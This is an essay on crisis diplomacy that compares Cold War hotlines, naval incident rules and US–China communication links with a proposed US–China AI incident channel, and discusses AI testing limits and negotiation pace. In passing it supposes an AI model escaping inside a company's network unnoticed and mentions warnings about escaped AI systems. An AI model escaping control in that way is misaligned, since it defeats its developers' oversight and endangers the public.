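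During the Six-Day War of June 1967, the American and Soviet governments exchanged about 20 messages over their hotline. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate and help. Soviet commanders who saw those aircraft on radar might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

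Leaders could still lie over the hotline. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used it to protest, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had just killed the head of that government.

Washington and Moscow agreed on when to send a warning in 1971, eight years after the line opened. Each would immediately notify the other of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of any unidentified objects detected by its warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. The AI channel could develop the same way, with a simple line first and rules on when to send a warning later. But Washington and Moscow had working equipment and a duty to deliver messages from the start, and the public does not know whether the AI channel has either.

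In 2013 the United States and Russia extended another Cold War link, between their nuclear risk reduction centres, to cover cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the message but denied responsibility. The United States could do little more through the link than complain about a deliberate operation.

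### Rules for ships at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other, and some ships collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required crews to keep clear of ships launching aircraft, to signal their intentions and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side. The navies exchanged information about collisions and met every year to discuss complaints. By one commonly cited American count, incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 soon after the agreement. But they did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

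The agreement worked partly because it did not restrict the size or purpose of either fleet. Both navies could be victims, and naval officers ran the meetings away from most political arguments. Both sides also saw each incident, so neither could simply hide it. This is not true of AI accidents, because a model can escape inside a company's network long before a foreign government sees any sign of it.

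### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders have had a hotline since 1998, and their defence ministries have had one since 2008, but communication has still broken down in crises. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. For hours, American diplomats could not get senior Chinese officials to respond. China cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023 it refused a call from the American defence secretary immediately after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

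Chinese officials often think crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate near China, which they don't want to encourage. Officers may also lack permission to answer until senior leaders have decided what to say. Better equipment would not solve either problem.

The lines have worked when both sides wanted to talk. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that China feared an attack. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, who took the call. Milley assured him that no attack was coming. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

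An escaped AI system might be easier to discuss than a spy plane, because China could answer a warning about one without appearing to accept American patrols. But the AI dialogue began inside the trade consultations, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If those consultations broke down, China could suspend the AI dialogue, as it suspended military talks because of disputes over Taiwan. If technical staff ran a separate channel, as the navies did, it would be more likely to survive.

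### What rivals could share at acceptable risk

Technical staff would need to know what they could discuss without helping the other side. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), a group of researchers from several countries, examined this in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They assessed safety research by three criteria:

- whether it could advance dangerous capabilities;
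- whether it could expose sensitive information;
- whether it could give a rival opportunities to do harm.

They concluded that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Verification research can produce devices that both countries inspect, although engineers would have to avoid revealing how to break into a data centre. Shared protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common scale for incident severity or a standard reporting form, and they need not include model weights or training methods.

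Joint work on tests for biological weapons looks much riskier by the same criteria. A detailed test shows which steps the tester considers important, so it could help a weapons programme. The two countries could instead agree on how to document a test while keeping the questions secret. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggests starting with technical information that reveals no sensitive details, but warns that distrust could impede even that.

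Bucknall and colleagues' conclusion supports the incident channel particularly well, because the channel lacks the kind of protocol they consider relatively safe to develop. It is weaker evidence on whether either government would accept a limit, since two rivals can agree on how to measure a model's abilities and still disagree about which models to ban.

### Accepting limits

Rivals have sometimes moved quickly from warnings to limits. In August 1963, less than two months after the hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The missile crisis had frightened them, and they had already been discussing a test ban for five years. They could also detect most of the banned tests from outside each other's territory. The treaty left underground tests legal, partly because the governments could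 not agree on inspections.

In September 2015, the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial advantage, and they set up a hotline for cybercrime cases. The American security firm FireEye found the following year that Chinese groups were breaking into far fewer networks, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement. The threat of American sanctions probably helped secure China's promise, but without agreed inspections the two governments had no common way to settle whether China was keeping it.

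A modest limit on AI could require developers to test systems before release. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries expected to exchange testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could then enforce the same minimum tests at home without admitting foreign inspectors. A ceiling on training would be much more demanding, because each country would have to trust or inspect the other's largest data centres, and the US government currently treats its lead in such data centres as a form of protection.

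### Diplomacy and the pace of AI

A simple line takes much less time to negotiate than a broad treaty.

| Agreement | Starting point | Text agreed | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | Missile crisis, October 1962 | June 1963 | August 1963 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | American proposal, 1968 | May 1972 | May 1972 |
| NPT | UN call for a treaty, December 1961 | July 1968 | March 1970 |
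| Pandemic Agreement | WHO members' decision to negotiate, December 2021 | May 2025 | Not yet in force |
| US–China AI incident channel | American proposal, 20 September 2026 | 25 September 2026 (announcement only) | No start date announced |

The two governments announced the AI channel within five days of the American proposal because they left nearly all the details for later. For the hotline, a text with such details came eight months after the crisis. On that schedule, a similar text for AI would be ready around May 2027. Open-weight models follow the frontier so closely that criminals could probably by then download models that hack about as well as the best models of September 2026.

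WHO members decided to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They adopted the text nearly three and a half years later, a month after OpenAI released o3, which beat most specialists in a virology test. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given AI capability tenfold a year, they would cut it nearly 3,000-fold over a negotiation that long. Suppose negotiators began with a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. By the time they finished, a developer could match what that ceiling once allowed with about 3 × 10²² operations, a tenth of what it took to train GPT-3. The tenfold rate may not last, but even a threefold rate would make the ceiling about 45 times too high.

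Negotiators could agree on a procedure for changing the limit, so that they don't have to start again each time. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten controls on chemicals it already covers, and the changes bind all members without new ratification. An American and Chinese commission could similarly revise a list of required tests or a ceiling on training every few months. The two governments would still have to agree on the first limit and on who may check compliance.
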